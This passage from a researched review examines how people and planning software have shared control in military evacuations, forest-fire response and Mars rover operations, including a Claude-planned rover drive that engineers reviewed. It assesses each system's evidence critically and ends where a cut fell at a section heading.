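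Military staff have started using general-purpose AI on a large scale. More than 1.3 million personnel used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform within five months of its launch, according to a Pentagon statement cited in an analysis from Fudan University. That figure covers every kind of work, so it doesn't show how many people use the platform to plan operations or how much they let it decide.

Some evidence comes from a military planning team that used a tool controlled by written prompts. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that some members got better results because they persisted with the tool, but it also describes them as a self-selecting group. Officers who got poor answers early on may have stopped using the tool, so the opinions of those who remained could make it look better than it was.

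## How well did it work in evacuations and fires?

The officers who judged CADET's plans had to grade large tables of activities, and their grades varied widely. An evacuation is easier to score because somebody can count how many people reach safety. In the late 1990s, researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory and the University of Maryland built HICAP, an evacuation planner, and scored its user's choices this way in a military simulator. A few years later, a team at the University of Granada built SIADEX for forest fires in southern Spain. HICAP's operator picks methods from a ranked list, but SIADEX's developers concluded that fire experts had no time to do that at a computer.

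### From doctrine to a list of cases

HICAP was a prototype for planning noncombatant evacuation operations, in which troops enter a foreign country and take endangered civilians to safety. *HICAP* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and colleagues, 1999) describes what can go wrong when people plan these operations by hand. Military doctrine requires that evacuees be inspected before they board. When American forces evacuated civilians from Mogadishu in January 1991, in Operation Eastern Exit, nobody assigned that task to a ground team, and one evacuee produced a weapon aboard a helicopter. The weapon was confiscated at once.

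HICAP's task editor makes such gaps easier to spot. The researchers encoded evacuation doctrine as a network of more than 200 tasks and linked tasks to the units responsible for them, so the operator can check that every task has a unit. She can also add, delete or reassign tasks, as commanders often need to do. For example, doctrine calls for sending a small command team ahead of the main force, but in Eastern Exit the danger was so urgent that both went in together.

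If doctrine gives only one way to break down a task, HICAP applies it automatically. Other tasks have several methods, called cases. Some cases are standard procedures from manuals, and others are records of how people did the task in an earlier operation.

To expand one of these tasks, the operator selects it, and the program lists the cases that could apply, along with questions about the situation. The questions that occur most often among the top-ranked cases come first, but she can answer any question on the list. After each answer, the program reranks the cases and the questions. The dialogue ends when she picks a case.

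In the researchers' example, the operator has to decide where evacuees will assemble. The standard place is the embassy. She is asked whether there are hostile forces between the embassy and the evacuees, and she can answer "uncertain" instead of having to guess "yes" or "no". That answer perfectly matches a case written for this situation. The case has two subtasks: send a drone, and determine whether hostile forces are present. If the drone finds some, another dialogue can lead her to the solution from Eastern Exit, where an escorted transport brought the evacuees to the embassy.

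### How HICAP ranks the cases

Muñoz-Avila, McFarlane and colleagues (1999), in *Using Guidelines to Constrain Interactive Case-Based HTN Planning*, give the formula for a case's score:

score = (matches − mismatches) / number of questions in the case

A match is a question the operator answered the same way as the case, and a mismatch is one she answered differently. Unanswered questions count only in the denominator. The score therefore runs from −1, when every question is a mismatch, to 1, when every question is a match.

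Suppose the clinic dispatcher wants to move her sixty people to the port, and the library has two past episodes. She has answered six questions so far.

| Past episode | What was true then | Her answers now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy | Bridge open, no gunmen on the road, drivers who knew the route, daylight | The bridge is closed; the other three match | (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 |
| Airlift | Fine weather, clear runway, fuel at the airstrip, passengers fit to fly | The first two match; the other two are unanswered | (2 − 0)/4 = 0.5 |

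The two cases tie, although trucks can't cross a closed bridge. The formula gives each question in a case the same weight, so a closed bridge counts no more than drivers who don't know the way. If she then reports that the airstrip has fuel, the airlift rises to 0.75 and leads. If she reports instead that some passengers are unfit to fly, the airlift falls to 0.25 and the convoy leads.

HICAP would let her pick the convoy anyway, because it is a past episode. She could select a standard procedure only after answering all its questions, and every answer would have to match.

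Muñoz-Avila and colleagues justify the difference by the purpose of each kind of case. A standard procedure covers the typical situation, and its conditions are usually rigid. Past episodes cover situations that the procedures don't. The standard evacuation procedure is to gather everyone at the embassy before troops arrive. In Eastern Exit, some people couldn't get there through the dangerous streets, and no escorted transport was available until the troops had landed. In another evacuation, Operation Sharp Edge, evacuees had gathered in several places and needed separate pickups. If HICAP required a perfect match, an operator could reuse these solutions only in a crisis almost identical to the original.

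This is a good reason to tolerate some mismatches, but the operator has to work out which ones to accept. HICAP gave her less help with this than PASSAT's constraint checks would have. In 1999, its developers still planned to add task durations and resource tracking, so the program couldn't have shown the dispatcher that an airlift with one aircraft would reach the port five minutes late. If she later corrects an answer, HICAP reranks the cases but doesn't change the plan. A dispatcher who had chosen the convoy before she learned about the bridge would have to notice the new ranking and replace the convoy herself.

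The formula also favours cases with few questions. After one matching answer about the weather, a case with only that question gets a perfect score, while a case with the same question and three others gets 0.25. HICAP alerts the user when one case's questions and answers are a subset of another's, so that she can revise or delete one of the cases.

### Sixty-four evacuees and two kinds of missile

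To test whether HICAP led people to good plans, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues asked its user to decide only how to move 64 evacuees from a crossroads outside a city to the embassy. The four options were eight armoured trucks carrying eight people each, with or without an escort of eight tanks, and eight transport helicopters, with or without an escort of eight attack helicopters.

The researchers set up two scenarios in a simulator that the Marine Corps used for training. Both had two-person enemy teams in the same positions with automatic rifles and a missile launcher, but the missiles were anti-tank in one and anti-air in the other. One researcher ran the simulator. Another used HICAP without knowing anything about the enemy teams beforehand, and had to learn about them through the program's questions. The researchers then simulated all four options ten times in each scenario, for a total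 of 80 runs of about 15 minutes each.

These are the average losses per run:

| Option | Evacuees lost, anti-tank | Friendly units lost, anti-tank | Evacuees lost, anti-air | Friendly units lost, anti-air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 6.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Trucks with tanks | 3.2 | 7.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Helicopters | 56 | 7.0 | 64 | 8.0 |
| Helicopters with attack helicopters | 0 | 0.8 | 20 | 6.3 |

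HICAP's user chose escorted helicopters in the scenario with anti-tank missiles and escorted trucks in the one with anti-air missiles, and so lost no evacuees in either. The choice wasn't obvious, since someone who assumed helicopters were safe from anti-tank missiles and sent them without an escort would have lost 56 of the 64 evacuees.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compared HICAP with three simpler strategies: choosing at random, always sending an escort, and repeating the most common plan in recent evacuations, which was trucks with tanks. Averaging the figures above gives the mean number of evacuees lost under each strategy.

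| Strategy | Evacuees lost, anti-tank | Evacuees lost, anti-air |
|---|---|---|
| HICAP's user | 0 | 0 |
| Most common recent plan | 3.2 | 0 |
| Always send an escort | 1.6 | 10 |
| Choose at random | 16.4 | 21 |

They concluded that HICAP's plans were better overall because they suited each scenario. HICAP's advantage over the most common plan is narrower than that suggests. In the anti-air scenario, HICAP's user chose that same plan. In the anti-tank scenario, trucks with tanks lost an average of 3.2 evacuees over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 10.1, which is possible only if one run lost 32 people and the other nine lost nobody. The difference in evacuees therefore comes from a single bad run. The difference in friendly units lost is much more reliable, at 7.4 against 0.8, with a standard deviation of 1.5 for each.

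A bigger problem with crediting HICAP itself is that its user could find out what missiles the enemy had, and none of the simpler strategies used that information. An experienced officer who knew about the missiles might have made the same two choices without any software. The experiment supports the uncontroversial point that it helps to learn about the enemy before choosing a method. But because it included no such officer, it doesn't show whether HICAP's questions and rankings make people better at this.

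The 80 runs measured how good the four options were, but HICAP's user made only two decisions, so the sample is smaller than the number of runs might suggest. Someone guessing would have had a one-in-eight chance of picking an option that lost no evacuees in both scenarios. The user was also one of the researchers, who may have known which questions mattered. The test covered only one choice, with nothing below it to break down further, so it left out most of what makes hierarchical planning hard, such as a method that fails three levels down.

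Nau and Munoz-Avila (1999) described the evaluation as an initial one in *Case-Based Reasoning for Decision Making*, a progress report to the laboratory that funded the work, and planned a large-scale experiment for the following year. The team also intended to have military mission planners test HICAP in controlled studies once it was part of a larger Navy system.

### When SiN asks the operator

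With HICAP, the operator had to pick a case for every task that had more than one. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and colleagues (2001) reduced this work in *SiN* by joining HICAP's dialogue to the automatic planner SHOP. The two share one description of the situation, so SHOP can use the operator's answer that the bridge is closed, and the dialogue takes into account any fuel used up by a flight SHOP has planned.

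Either SHOP or the dialogue is in control at any time, and two rules decide when control changes hands:

- If SHOP is in control and has a method that works for the next task, it applies the method and keeps control. If it has none but the library has cases for the task, the dialogue takes over.
- If the dialogue is in control, it offers the operator the cases whose preconditions hold. If she picks one, the dialogue keeps control. If there are no such cases, or she doesn't want any of them, SHOP takes over as long as it can expand the task.

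If neither rule applies, the program backtracks, and it reports a failure if it can't.

At the clinic, SHOP might have a method for assembling the patients but none for moving them. It would expand the first task on its own and then prompt the dispatcher about the second, which saves her from approving routine steps. But suppose Road is a SHOP method and Air is a past episode. If SHOP is in control when it reaches the move and the bridge is open, it applies Road without showing her Air. If the dialogue is in control, she can choose Air. She would probably want to make this choice herself more than any other, but whether she can depends on how each method is stored and what the previous task was, not on how important the decision is.

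SiN also matches cases differently from HICAP, which allowed the operator to apply a past episode even when some of its preconditions didn't hold. In SiN, all of a case's preconditions must hold. Each case also has a separate list of questions and preferred answers, which only affect the ranking. For example, a library author could make "bridge open" a precondition of the convoy and "daylight" a preference. The convoy would then disappear from the dispatcher's list when the bridge closed, but stay there after dark.

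Whoever writes the cases still has to choose the preferences carefully. In one of the paper's examples, the helicopter case has one preference, for fine weather, and the ground transport case has two, for rainy weather and for no imminent danger to the evacuees. If it is raining and there is no danger, HICAP's formula gives ground transport a score of 1 and helicopters −1, which makes sense because flying in rain is risky. If the evacuees are in imminent danger and it is still raining, ground transport drops to 0 but helicopters stay at −1. The slower option therefore still ranks first, though the question about danger was presumably meant to favour speed. The operator can ignore the ranking and choose helicopters if any are available.

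Muñoz-Avila and colleagues proved that, with strict preconditions, the operator's choices never lead to an invalid plan. If SiN returns a plan, SHOP could have produced the same plan from any complete library consistent with SiN's methods and cases. If SiN finds no plan, at least one of those libraries yields no plan either. The proof matches each expansion in SiN, whether SHOP or the operator chose it, with an expansion that SHOP could have made. The theorem assumes that the tasks are in a fixed order. It also takes the cases as given, so it guarantees that the plan follows the library but not that the plan is good.

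Combining the two components may also reduce the work of building the library. An earlier paper, *Integrating Conversational Case Retrieval with Generative Planning*, reported that SiN needed quadratically fewer cases in a travel-planning experiment.

The 2001 tests of SiN used a simulated user, a program that answered the questions with a built-in bias and always picked the top-ranked case. The first test planned trips from Washington to New York. The researchers generated 300 plans and simulated each one ten times. Trips planned with a bias towards the bus took 676 minutes on average, compared with 375 minutes with a bias towards flying, but cost a quarter as much. Trains came in between on time and cost. Flying was the least reliable because delays caused travellers to miss connections. 77% of those trips succeeded, compared with 92% by bus and 94% by train.

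The second test covered evacuation planning, with 200 plans and 2,000 simulated runs. With a bias towards helicopters, operations took 38.5 hours and 11% of evacuees became casualties, compared with 48.1 hours and 16% with a bias towards ground vehicles.

These results show that SiN's plans followed the user's preferences even though the program started with incomplete information. The researchers point out that real users might do better or worse than the simple bias used in the experiment. The casualty figures are a poor guide to evacuations. Helicopters look safer here partly because the researchers treated land travel as generally riskier. In the HICAP experiment, unescorted helicopters lost almost everyone. Each result depends on the threats someone put into the simulation, and a past episode in a case library has the same limitation.

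### Setting goals for a forest fire

The evacuation planners assumed that the operator had time for a conversation, but Garcia Perez, Palao Reines and colleagues (2006) report in *Planning process from a user perspective* that experts fighting a forest fire don't have time to sit down at a computer. The Granada team therefore designed its SIADEX system for the government of Andalusia so that managers set the goals, an HTN planner generates the plan, and the managers accept or reject it.

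A fire manager could influence a good deal before the planner started. Technical staff entered the target areas, the general attack procedures and an estimate of how many resources to use, according to *Plan design, execution and monitoring for crisis episodes* by Castillo, Fdez-Olivares and colleagues (2006). They could draw the areas on a digital map in software they already had. Administrative staff kept the list of resources up to date through a web browser. The list included 341 brigades, 94 pumping vehicles and 27 helicopters for spraying water, according to *Reducing the impact of AI Planning on end users*, also by Castillo, Fdez-Olivares and colleagues.

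Only a planning expert could change the methods. Andalusia's fire service had written down its protocols only in training and working documents, so the developers translated them into the planner's language by hand. Castillo and colleagues admit they were unhappy with this because it severely reduced the staff's independence. A fire chief who thought a method sent the brigades in too early could reject the plan, but she would have to persuade a specialist to correct the method, which wouldn't be practical during a fire.

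Managers could do more than accept or reject a finished plan. The developers divided the plan into parts, each of which depended on decisions in the part before. The planner could start from the current situation and a set of actions already decided, and then generate the rest. A manager could therefore settle the early part of an operation before the program planned what followed, which gave her some step-by-step control without a menu of methods. Luis Castillo, who led the project, told his university's news service that he also wanted the program to offer complete alternatives to plan A, "options B, C, or D" (Canal UGR, *Researchers of the UGR develop an intelligent system*).

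Charade, an earlier planner for first attacks on forest fires, retrieved plans from past fires, and the user adapted one to the new fire. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues note that Charade supported this interactively but had no hierarchy of guidelines like HICAP's. A chief who has fought many fires may find an old plan easier to judge than a newly generated one, because she can ask how the past fire went. But the old plan may suit the new fire badly, and without a hierarchy she could more easily drop a step that doctrine requires.

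### Reading the plan and changing it

A manager has to understand a plan to accept or reject it. Garcia Perez and colleagues found that experts struggled with generated plans of hundreds of actions, much as the officers at Fort Leavenworth had trouble with CADET's matrix. SIADEX therefore showed people different views of the same plan. The operations chief saw the overall strategy, and the logistics chief saw the brigades' shifts and supplies.

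Staff could also open the plan in programs they already used, as a timeline in the mapping software, a spreadsheet in Excel, or a Gantt chart (which shows activities as bars along a calendar) in Microsoft Project. The developers thought Microsoft Project worked well because people could filter and query the plan there. But none of the views showed why the planner had chosen one method over another, and the team was still working on a language for asking questions about plans.

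Fires also change quickly, so the plan has to change too. SIADEX stored times as ranges, using the kind of constraint network that Dechter and colleagues introduced. For example, it could schedule an aircraft to refuel between 10:00 and 10:30, so that a small delay didn't require a new plan. For bigger changes, staff would stop the current plan, update the program's information about the situation and have it plan the rest. The program used the old plan's hierarchy to search for a similar new plan, to avoid confusing the people following it.

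Deciding who should control changes to a plan was harder than generating plans quickly. Canal UGR reported that SIADEX could generate more than 1,000 operations in a second, and the team was aiming to revise plans within three or four minutes. The 2006 demonstration paper calls repair and replanning with the user's participation the most important unfinished work. A manager would probably need that feature during a fire more than the ability to generate a first plan.

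### Was SIADEX used at real fires?

In 2006, SIADEX was about 75% complete. The team planned to introduce its resource database and test the planner on real fires that summer, then deploy the planner fully in summer 2007. Canal UGR described a more modest first use for the finished software, which was to train firefighting staff by letting them practise designing plans without putting anyone at risk.

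By 2007, staff could call the planner with a button in their mapping software. But the paper from that year describes no fire at which a manager accepted or rejected one of its plans. Neither does MITECO's *Inventario de tecnologías disponibles en España para la lucha contra la desertificación*, a collection of fact sheets from Spain's environment ministry. Its sheet on SIADEX, from December 2008, lists real fires and re-creations of past ones as possible uses, and notes that technicians currently designed their plans by hand. (Some of that wording may be older, since parts of the sheet still describe the software as a future tool.)

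According to the sheet, a paper on SIADEX won the award for best application paper at the main conference on automated planning in 2006. The award is good evidence that other researchers admired the engineering, but we can learn little from it about the quality of the plans. Neither 2006 paper by the developers compares the plans with ones that fire staff made by hand. So the evidence on SIADEX is weaker than the evidence on HICAP, which at least included a count of simulated casualties.

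The obstacles the developers listed suggest why people might be slow to adopt a planner like this. Experts had to give up time to explain their work, and the software had to fit into routines that people were reluctant to change. The encoded knowledge was also too complex for the experts to check directly. Garcia Perez and colleagues considered getting knowledge out of experts the most difficult part of the project, harder than the planning algorithm. HICAP's designers had less of this problem because American evacuation doctrine was already published as a list of tasks.

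SIADEX was part of SIGDIF, Andalusia's integrated system for managing forest fires. In 2024, the regional government presented a new SIGDIF called fiResponse, which cost about €2.5 million. esmartcity.es (2024) describes it as a way to help the administration and emergency crews work together, using recent software, communications and mobile devices. A replacement after more than fifteen years would be normal even for a planner that crews had relied on every summer, so this one doesn't show whether crews ever used SIADEX to fight a fire.

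## How well did shared planning work in space missions?

Ground staff used MAPGEN on a real mission, whereas it is unclear whether anyone used SIADEX at a real fire. MAPGEN helped them plan the work of Spirit and Opportunity, the two rovers that NASA landed on Mars in January 2004. Staff were still using it every day more than two years later, according to *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina and Morris, 2007).

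MAPGEN's operators mostly decided which activities to include and when to do them. They didn't choose between methods. If a scientist asked for a measurement with the robotic arm, the program used fixed rules to break it down into sub-activities. MAPGEN is therefore good evidence about how a person and a program can share control of a plan, but weaker evidence about choosing methods.

### A new plan every Martian day

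The rovers received new commands every sol, or Martian day, which lasts about 24 hours and 40 minutes. In *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues explain that ground staff had 19.5 hours to study the latest data, agree on what to do next and prepare the commands. Scientists requested more observations than a rover could make so that no time or energy would go unused. The operator, called the Tactical Activity Planner, then had to fit in as much science as possible without breaking any flight rules, which might, for example, forbid moving the arm while the rover is driving.

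On earlier missions, people usually built these plans by hand and then used software to check for broken rules. MAPGEN enforced the rules while the operator worked. In *MAPGEN*, Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues give the example of a picture that the rover must take between 10:10 and 10:30. With the older approach, the operator could schedule it for 11:00 and then get a warning. In MAPGEN, she can't drag the picture past the end of the permitted period on the timeline.

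Requests that were not yet in the plan waited in a list called the hopper. The operator could add them with three commands:

| Command | What the operator decides | What the program decides |
|---|---|---|
| Plan all | Nothing beyond the requests, priorities and constraints already entered | Which requests to include, and when |
| Plan selected goals | Which requests to add next | When to do them, given the plan so far |
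| Place selected goals | One activity and its approximate time | The exact time, as close as possible to hers |

The program limited its search effort for each activity according to the activity's priority, and left the activity out if it reached that limit. This kept the operator from waiting too long, but it could leave out an observation that would have fitted.

### Moving one activity

Suppose the operator has an arm measurement from 10:00 to 11:00 and a drive from 11:30 to 13:00, and the drive must end by 14:00. The rover can't do both at once, and the program has put the measurement first. If she drags the measurement to 10:15, the drive stays where it is. If she drags it to 11:00, the measurement ends at 12:00 and the drive moves half an hour later, to start at 12:00. She can't drag the measurement past 11:30, because the drive would finish after 14:00. MAPGEN's developers called this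 a constrained move, and it relies on the interval checking that Dechter and colleagues described.

She needs a different command, the super-move, to put the drive first, because an ordinary move keeps the order the program chose. Bresina and colleagues explain that a super-move is a small replanning operation. The program takes the activity out of the plan and searches for a new plan with that activity as close as possible to where she drops it. If it can't find one, it keeps the old plan.

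MAPGEN was also designed to change the existing plan as little as possible. It stored the activities' previous times in a reference schedule and displayed the valid schedule closest to it. When the measurement moves to 11:00, the drive can start at any time from 12:00 to 12:30. MAPGEN picks 12:00, the time closest to the original 11:30.

The reference schedule didn't have to follow the rules, so the operator could lay out a rough version of the day in the hopper and have the program turn it into a valid plan with similar times.

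### Why operators avoided "plan all"

Operators rarely used "Plan all", even though Bresina and colleagues report that its plans were near-optimal in the number of observations they contained, which was the measure its developers had set for it.

One reason was the approval meeting, where the operator had to defend her plan. Plans from "plan all" tended to lack a structure that was easy to follow. For example, the program might schedule a rock to be measured in the morning and photographed late in the afternoon, with three unrelated activities in between. This order might be the only way to fit in one more observation, but nobody at the meeting could tell that from the plan.

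The plans were also often worse by standards that nobody had entered into the program. Scientists thought some observations were easier to give up than others, and staff cared about how hard a plan would be to turn into commands. Better explanations would not have solved this problem, because the plans themselves were worse.

Operators preferred to apply "plan selected goals" several times. The final plan was similar to the one "plan all" produced, but they found this approach more intuitive, partly because they could adjust the plan as it grew. They also had a complete plan ready at almost any point, which would help if they ran out of time before the meeting.

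CADET's officers, by contrast, switched to generating the whole plan at once. MAPGEN's operators chose what to add at each step, while CADET's officers mostly saw what the program had just added. MAPGEN's operators also had to defend the result in person. Either of these differences could explain the contrast, but neither group took part in an experiment to test this. The MAPGEN finding is the developers' own observation, and they gave no counts of how often operators used each command.

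### What operators could not ask for

The clearest lesson Bresina and colleagues drew from MAPGEN was that it needed to show operators why it couldn't do something, such as insert an activity at a particular time. It could display a nogood, which is a set of constraints that can't all be satisfied together, and operators found this useful when they were editing the scientists' constraints. But when they were building a plan, a nogood could contain hundreds of constraints, and only the developers used it, for debugging.

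Suppose an image won't fit before a drive. The nogood might include the time needed to heat, unfold, use and fold the arm for an earlier measurement, followed by the gap that scientists wanted between measurement and image. It might also include several orderings that the program had chosen to keep other activities from overlapping. The developers worked on shortening such lists in two steps:

- Replace sub-activities with their total duration, for example "the arm measurement takes 60 minutes".
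- Merge a run of durations and scientists' constraints into one statement, for example "the image must start at least 90 minutes after the measurement starts".

On examples from the mission, these steps typically made a nogood about ten times shorter. But a nogood with 300 constraints would still have about 30, which is a lot to read under time pressure. Some of these would be orderings the program had chosen, so the operator might not recognize them. The developers suggested letting her expand any part of the summary that puzzled her.

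Scientists also couldn't state preferences, only hard constraints. They could require three images of the atmosphere to be between 30 minutes and six hours apart, but couldn't ask for the widest possible spacing. An operator could approximate this by requiring a gap of three hours, then trying two and a half if that failed. Bresina and colleagues considered this too slow.

MAPGEN also didn't let operators temporarily break a rule to see what they would gain, which PASSAT allowed. Its method of working out the consequences of a change failed if the plan contained a violation, so the program kept the plan valid at all times. This also made constrained moves possible. The developers designed a way to switch rules off and on again but never had the chance to build it.

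Operators also wanted to freeze part of a plan. An operator who had settled the morning's plan with the scientists couldn't stop the program from changing it to make room for something in the afternoon. The policy of making small changes reduced this risk but didn't remove it.

### Did MAPGEN produce more science?

Ai-Chang and colleagues wrote that MAPGEN let engineers build "more complex plans that achieve more science in less time". They gave no figures and didn't explain how they reached this conclusion. Both rovers used MAPGEN, so neither could serve as a comparison.

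Nobody seems to have published a fair test of MAPGEN. Such a test would have given the same day's requests to two teams, one with MAPGEN and one with only the older plan editor, and compared the observations they fitted in and the hours they took. Years of daily use show that the software was good enough for a demanding job, but the mission had made it a required part of the ground system. The operators' preference for "plan selected goals" is better evidence about how to share control, because they were free to use "plan all" instead.

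### Choosing an algorithm for Mars Express

The European Space Agency (ESA) had a narrower planning problem with Mars Express, a probe it launched in June 2003. The probe could point at Mars to make observations or at Earth to send data, but not both at once. It therefore stored data in memory and sent them later. If a section of the memory filled, new data overwrote the oldest.

*User Interaction with an Automated Solver* (2004) describes MEXAR, a program that schedules these transmissions. Cortellessa, Cesta and colleagues expected ESA's mission planners to distrust a "black box", the same complaint Colonel Plebanek had made about SOCAP, so they aimed for a "glass box". MEXAR showed the problem and the solution on timelines and in tables like those the planners already used.

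The operator picked one of two algorithms to produce a first solution and could then run another to improve it. She could save several versions, compare how quickly each one delivered the data, and decide which to use. Choosing the algorithms gave her control over how the program searched, but she didn't break down the task herself.

The team couldn't test MEXAR on ESA's planners during development, so they tested it on four doctoral students and research programmers who had experience with planning software. The participants said what they were thinking as they used it. They liked the timelines and used the tables to check details. But the algorithms and their settings were explained poorly or not at all, so participants tended to choose among them at random.

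Four people are enough to reveal a problem like this, but not to show how common it would be. ESA's planners, who knew less about the algorithms, might have found the settings even harder. An operator who chooses at random has no real control, even if the program offers her a choice. She could also end up choosing at random from a menu of methods if she doesn't understand their names.

### From Curiosity to Perseverance

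Bresina and Morris write that MAPGEN's lessons influenced a planning system for Curiosity, the next large rover. But NASA didn't keep MAPGEN's automation. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) reports that the Spirit and Opportunity mission was the only NASA rover mission before Mars 2020 to use automated scheduling, and that science planners built the schedules for the others by hand.

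Teams also allowed more time than they needed. Curiosity's activities took 28% less time than predicted on average. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the rovers, explains that teams found it hard to predict durations and temperatures, so they added a margin that often went unused (NASA JPL, 2024).

NASA planned to use the same scheduling algorithm first on Earth and later on the Perseverance rover, which landed in February 2021. The algorithm places activities in order of priority and never goes back to move one, because that would take too long on the rover's slow computer.

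This can create dead ends. Suppose a high-priority measurement with the arm takes an hour and can happen at any time between 10:00 and 14:00. The scheduler puts it at 10:00. A second measurement must use the arm between 10:00 and 11:00, so it no longer fits, although both would fit if the first one started at 11:00.

A tool called Crosscheck helps the operator find the cause. It reruns the scheduler with fewer activities to find the earliest point at which the second measurement fails. It halves the range each time, so it can search 64 activities in about six runs. It then looks for the smallest set of constraints that leaves no possible time for the second measurement. In this example, those constraints are its permitted hours and its need for the arm. The operator can fix the problem by telling the scheduler not to start the first measurement before 11:00.

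Agrawal and colleagues report that in realistic plans such a set never contained more than three constraints. An operator can act on a list that short. The figure isn't directly comparable with MAPGEN's hundreds, because Crosscheck counts all constraints of one type as a single item and treats everything already scheduled as fixed, whereas a MAPGEN nogood could include a chain of constraints running through much of the plan.

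In weekly tests, science planners could usually tell from Crosscheck's notes what they needed to change, though some of its terms were unfamiliar to people without a background in scheduling. Agrawal and colleagues describe the tool's development but don't give a success rate.

Crosscheck also lists which activities use the most energy. In one example, these are wheel heating and arm heating, which the scheduler adds automatically. As with MAPGEN, fixed rules fill in these details. The operator can still influence them indirectly, for instance by moving a drive to a warmer time of day so the wheels need less heating.

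### Approving limits instead of times

On 5 October 2023, Perseverance began adjusting its own schedule. At first it could start activities early or late but had to keep them in order, as Waldram (2025) explains in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*. Later it could also reorder them, extend drives and fit in activities that scientists had marked as optional. It reschedules when it wakes up and when an activity fails or ends earlier or later than expected, among other triggers (NASA JPL, 2025).

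The team assured scientists that they would still control what the rover did and when each activity could happen, and that the rover would only choose times within those limits. By 29 January 2025, the rover had run its scheduler 6,917 times over 429 sols, or about 16 times per sol. People on Earth can't approve each schedule before the rover acts on it, so they have to approve the limits instead. Judging the whole range of schedules those limits allow is harder than reading a single timetable, but they don't have to predict how long every activity will take.

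More than 150 people took part in over ten hours of training for this change, and a specialist in the new scheduler helped with the daily work for about six months. Waldram counts 25 reports of anomalies related to the new system, six of them involving failed activities. None made the mission return to the old way of working. However, planning a sol took 6.5 hours on average, longer than the five hours the team had hoped for.

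The onboard software could also account for preferred times, a feature MAPGEN's users had wanted. The mission never switched it on because its expected usefulness didn't justify the effort of testing it and preparing staff to use it. Even when operators want to express preferences, a mission may decide that wide or narrow limits are good enough.

In *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (2026), Chien, Francis and Gaines report that the rover now spends much less time idle. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a gain in scientific productivity of more than 10%. MAPGEN's developers gave no such figure. But Perseverance's gain comes from letting the rover adjust times on the spot, so it doesn't show how much people on Earth gain from sharing the planning with a program.

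### By handrail or robotic arm?

Planning work for the International Space Station came closer to letting people choose methods. Bonasso and Boddy (2010), in *Eliciting Planning Information from Subject Matter Experts*, designed a way for flight controllers to write decompositions themselves. The controllers knew a lot about spacewalks but little about planning software, so the program would ask simpler questions instead of asking for preconditions. For example, it would ask whether the astronaut should be holding anything at the start.

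In their main example, an astronaut has to fetch a light from outside the station. A controller could write the method as a list of actions or as a list of goals:

| As actions | As goals |
|---|---|
| Pick up a bag | Have the bag |
| Travel to the light by handrail | Be at the light |
| Unbolt the light and put it in the bag | Have the light in the bag |

When the method is a list of actions, the astronaut always has to travel along the handrail and pick up the bag, even if she already has it. If the method lists goals instead, the planner can leave out the step of picking up the bag when she already has it, and she can travel by handrail, on a cart or on the station's robotic arm. The person who writes the method therefore decides how many choices the operator will have later.

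Goals aren't always better. If a safety rule requires astronauts to inspect the bag when they pick it up, a planner that skips the pickup may skip the inspection too. The clinic's baggage weighing had the same problem. Bonasso and Boddy describe only an initial design, and preparing the basic procedures and vocabulary had already taken them a year.

Astronauts on Mars would have to schedule more of their own work because getting an answer from Earth could take 40 minutes. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a NASA demonstration of a planner that added tasks for a water-quality analyser to the current schedule, two to three weeks ahead. This is useful for one piece of equipment, but crew members would need much more to arrange their whole day.

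MAPGEN's lessons may apply only partly to crews who plan their own days. An astronaut knows her own preferences and may not have to defend her plan at a meeting, so she might be more willing to let a program generate all of it. But she would also have less practice than a professional planner, and her crewmates might need the same equipment.

### A route planned by a language model

Engineers usually plan the Perseverance rover's route as a series of waypoints no more than about 100 metres apart. For the drives on 8 and 10 December 2025, Anthropic's Claude language models chose the waypoints instead, using images from orbit and data on slopes. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) gives the lengths of the drives as 210 and 246 metres.

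Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains how this worked. Engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticized and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers then ran the commands through their usual simulation, which checked more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route.

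The engineers made only minor changes to Claude's route. In one place, the route went through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level images showed the ripples more clearly than orbital images did, so the engineers divided that part of the route more finely than Claude had.

NASA JPL writes that the AI used the same images and data as human planners, but Anthropic says Claude had not seen the ground-level images. If Anthropic is right, the engineers made this correction using information that Claude lacked, like the doctor at the clinic who knows about two collapsed lungs. They could give Claude those images next time, but reviewers would still need to check for other missing information.

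Both drives succeeded, but the rover's own navigation helped. An animation of the 10 December drive shows Perseverance comparing possible paths as it goes. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that by then the rover had covered about three-quarters of its total distance in a mode that steers around obstacles and avoids areas people have marked off limits. A badly placed waypoint might therefore only have slowed it down. Two drives are also too few to show how often such routes would fail.

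The published accounts describe engineers editing a route rather than choosing between several, which is similar to how officers used CADET. The engineers forecast that Claude could halve the time they spend planning routes. A blind comparison of routes planned by people and by Claude would help to show whether quality stays the same.

People still appear to plan most routes. In August 2026, Loupia's *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* described AI route planning as something NASA was testing. In October 2026, NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* still described the waypoints as "selected by rover planners on Earth".

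There is pressure to automate more of this work. Maimone and colleagues report that between September 2024 and December 2025, 25 people left the team that operates Perseverance's wheels, arm and drill. They made up more than half of the team, and the mission replaced only 40% of them. A tool that halves planning time would be especially welcome in a team like that. But according to *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021), new operators have to train for months and shadow experienced colleagues before taking part in Mars operations. If engineers plan fewer routes by hand, they may also get less of the practice they need to spot a model's mistakes.

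## What do experiments show about how much detail to delegate?

Space missions had to produce a working plan every day, so nobody could vary how much the operator delegated to the program while keeping everything else the same. Researchers can do this in a simulator. One of the systems they tested, Playbook, is named after the set of plays that a sports team memorizes.

### Calling a play

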